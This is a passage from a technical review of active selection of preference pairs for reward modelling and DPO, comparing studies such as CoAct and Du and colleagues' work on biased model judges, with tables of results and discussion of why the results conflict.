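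The last row of the table complicates the case for adaptive querying. The method in that row pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a much smaller model of the same family and assumes that the first is better. This fixed design needs no judgments, and it gave the best DPO result. It did badly for reward models and lost much of its advantage with two alternatives to DPO. Still, the DPO result suggests that large-gap rules help DPO mainly by finding good training examples. If the ensemble already expects one response to win 95% of the time, a human judgment adds little to that example.

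Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest saving. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model online, in batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the program generated 16 responses and picked the pair on which the predictions of 100 small networks varied most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the model did as well as one trained offline on 200,000. But the offline model learned from responses the original chatbot had generated before training, and the online method included other improvements, so the tenfold saving doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing pairs. The paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at a million choices.

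### Sending only some pairs to a better judge

A team could let a model label the easy pairs and reserve people for the rest. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on mathematics and physics questions. The chatbot answers each question eight times, and the program pairs the most common answer, as the preferred response, with the rarest, as the rejected one. If the answers vary a lot, the program sends the pair to an "oracle" for checking. It also sends some pairs with consistent answers if the question is unlike those the chatbot is known to have got right. The chatbot trains on the remaining consistent pairs unchecked, and also invents new questions similar to the ones it can solve.

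The oracle in *CoAct* was GPT-5 with the correct answers, though the paper presents the method as collaboration between people and AI. The table shows accuracy after four rounds of 300 oracle labels.

| Chatbot and benchmark | Before training | Random | Best rival rule | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
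| Llama3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

Most of CoAct's advantage comes from the unchecked pairs and the invented questions, not from choosing what the oracle sees. When Xu and colleagues removed both, Llama3-8B's accuracy fell to 36.4%, 12.0% and 13.5% on the three benchmarks, below the best rival rule each time. The search for confident mistakes did work well. In the last round, 83% to 87% of the consistent pairs it sent to the oracle had the wrong label. But this method needs questions with a definite final answer, which a request for advice or a poem doesn't have.

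*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a small set of human labels with a larger number from a model judge, using a program to choose which pairs the model judge labels. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and included stored human votes and verdicts from 17 model judges. Each test used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 from a judge.

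Selecting which pairs to label can increase the effect of a judge's bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response. If the shorter response is better by 3, its chance of winning falls only from 95% to 92%. If the two are equally good, the longer one's chance rises from 50% to 62%. Selecting near ties therefore collects labels where the bias has the most influence.

Du and colleagues estimate the human preference and the judge's bias together, and they discount labels that can't separate the two. In the simplest case, the judge's labels carry information A about human preferences when the bias is known, but only

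A(1 − r²)

when it has to be estimated. Here r measures how closely quality and the source of the bias go together in the selected pairs. If the better response is nearly always the longer one, with an r of 0.9, 81% of the information is lost. The program therefore looks for pairs in which quality and length point in different directions.

Regret here is the loss from relying on the learned reward model instead of a reference model fitted to human votes. It started at 8.9 thousandths and fell to 4.9 with random pairs and 2.0 with the proposed method. Selecting the highest-entropy pairs raised it to 13.4, so the new labels made the reward model worse. Accuracy in predicting actual human votes differed very little, though. It was 58.22% with random pairs, 58.27% with the proposed method and 57.10% with the highest-entropy pairs.

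### Who supplied the labels

| Study | Source of the labels | Selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Stored human labels | 33% and 68% fewer labels |
| Zhao and Jun | Stored human labels, one per pair | More accurate |
| *Subspace Inference* | Stored crowd labels, in one test | No gain |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 models | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A model judge | Large gain or loss, depending on the rule |
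| Asghari and colleagues | Random choices simulated from a reward model | Main figure compares with offline training |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 with correct answers | Gain on most benchmarks |
| Du and colleagues | Stored verdicts of model judges and human votes | Less regret, or more with the entropy rule |

None of these experiments sent the selected pairs to live annotators. Stored human labels preserve disagreement, but they can't show how annotators would react to being given those pairs. A rule that favours near ties would give annotators one hard choice after another, and they might become tired or careless.

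A test with a model judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair can't show how a selection rule copes with human disagreement. If one response is better by 0.1 on the judge's scale, the judge picks it every time, while people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model would pick it 52% of the time.

The resulting error could overstate or understate a selection rule's advantage. A consistent judge makes rules that select near ties look better than they would with people, because it labels those pairs consistently where people's labels would be close to random. But it also makes rules that avoid near ties look less advantageous relative to random selection, because a random sample includes some close pairs and the judge labels those consistently too. The large-gap rules of Melikidze and colleagues might therefore have a greater advantage with human labels. Using several model judges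 wouldn't fix this unless they disagreed for the same reasons as people.

Asghari and colleagues partly avoid the problem by drawing each choice at random from the predicted probabilities, so their simulated annotators disagree on close pairs. But this disagreement follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the simulation includes no groups of annotators with different tastes.

### Why the results conflict

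The studies differ in many ways at once, so no comparison between them isolates a single cause. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

The choice of rule matters. Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts, judge and training method the same, and the gain from DPO still ranged from 1.6 to 12.7 points among the rules that used the ensemble. Active selection therefore can't be judged as a single method. But the rule alone doesn't explain why Oh and colleagues, who also preferred large differences, got a negative result. They took all their responses from one small chatbot, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's output with a weak one's. A rule can't find large differences in quality if the candidates are all about equally good.

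Choosing which pairs to label can beat random selection even when the responses come fresh from the current chatbot. The rival selection rules in the CoAct experiments used fresh responses, and the best of them beat random selection on five of the six combinations of chatbot and benchmark. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses are already so informative that random pairs are hard to improve on, which may be true in their setting but isn't a general rule.

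Repetition within batches explains why BALD failed on the Reddit data, since the same uncertainty score produced a 33% saving when combined with prompt variety. Repetition is less likely to explain the online DPO results, because there the chatbot keeps producing new responses.

In Melo and colleagues' experiments, the saving was 31% to 33% whether the frozen language model had 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters. This counts against another suggestion, that strong pretrained models leave little for selection to improve. The CoAct results suggest that the benefit depends instead on how much room a model has to improve on the task. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B started at 88%, and all the methods finished within 1.3 points of one another. On WebInstruct, it started at 36%, and the best method finished almost 10 points above random selection. For the weaker Llama3-8B, the best method's lead over random selection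 on WebInstruct was only about 6 points.

Label noise can't explain the conflict by itself. If it were the main cause, selection should work best with model judges and worst with people. But the clearest negative result for language models comes from model judges, and two of the positive results come from human labels. Noise may still affect which selection rule works. It should hurt rules that select near ties more than rules that favor variety, and the failure with crowd labels in the control tasks is at least consistent with that.

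The chatbot team could run its own test with live annotators by training one reward model on random pairs and another on selected pairs, then comparing their accuracy on new random pairs that people have judged. If the two models disagree on 10% of those pairs, 1,000 test judgments give the difference in accuracy a standard error of one percentage point, which is enough to detect a gain of two or three points. Detecting a gain of 0.05 points, the difference Du and colleagues found between their method and random selection, would take more than a million judgments.
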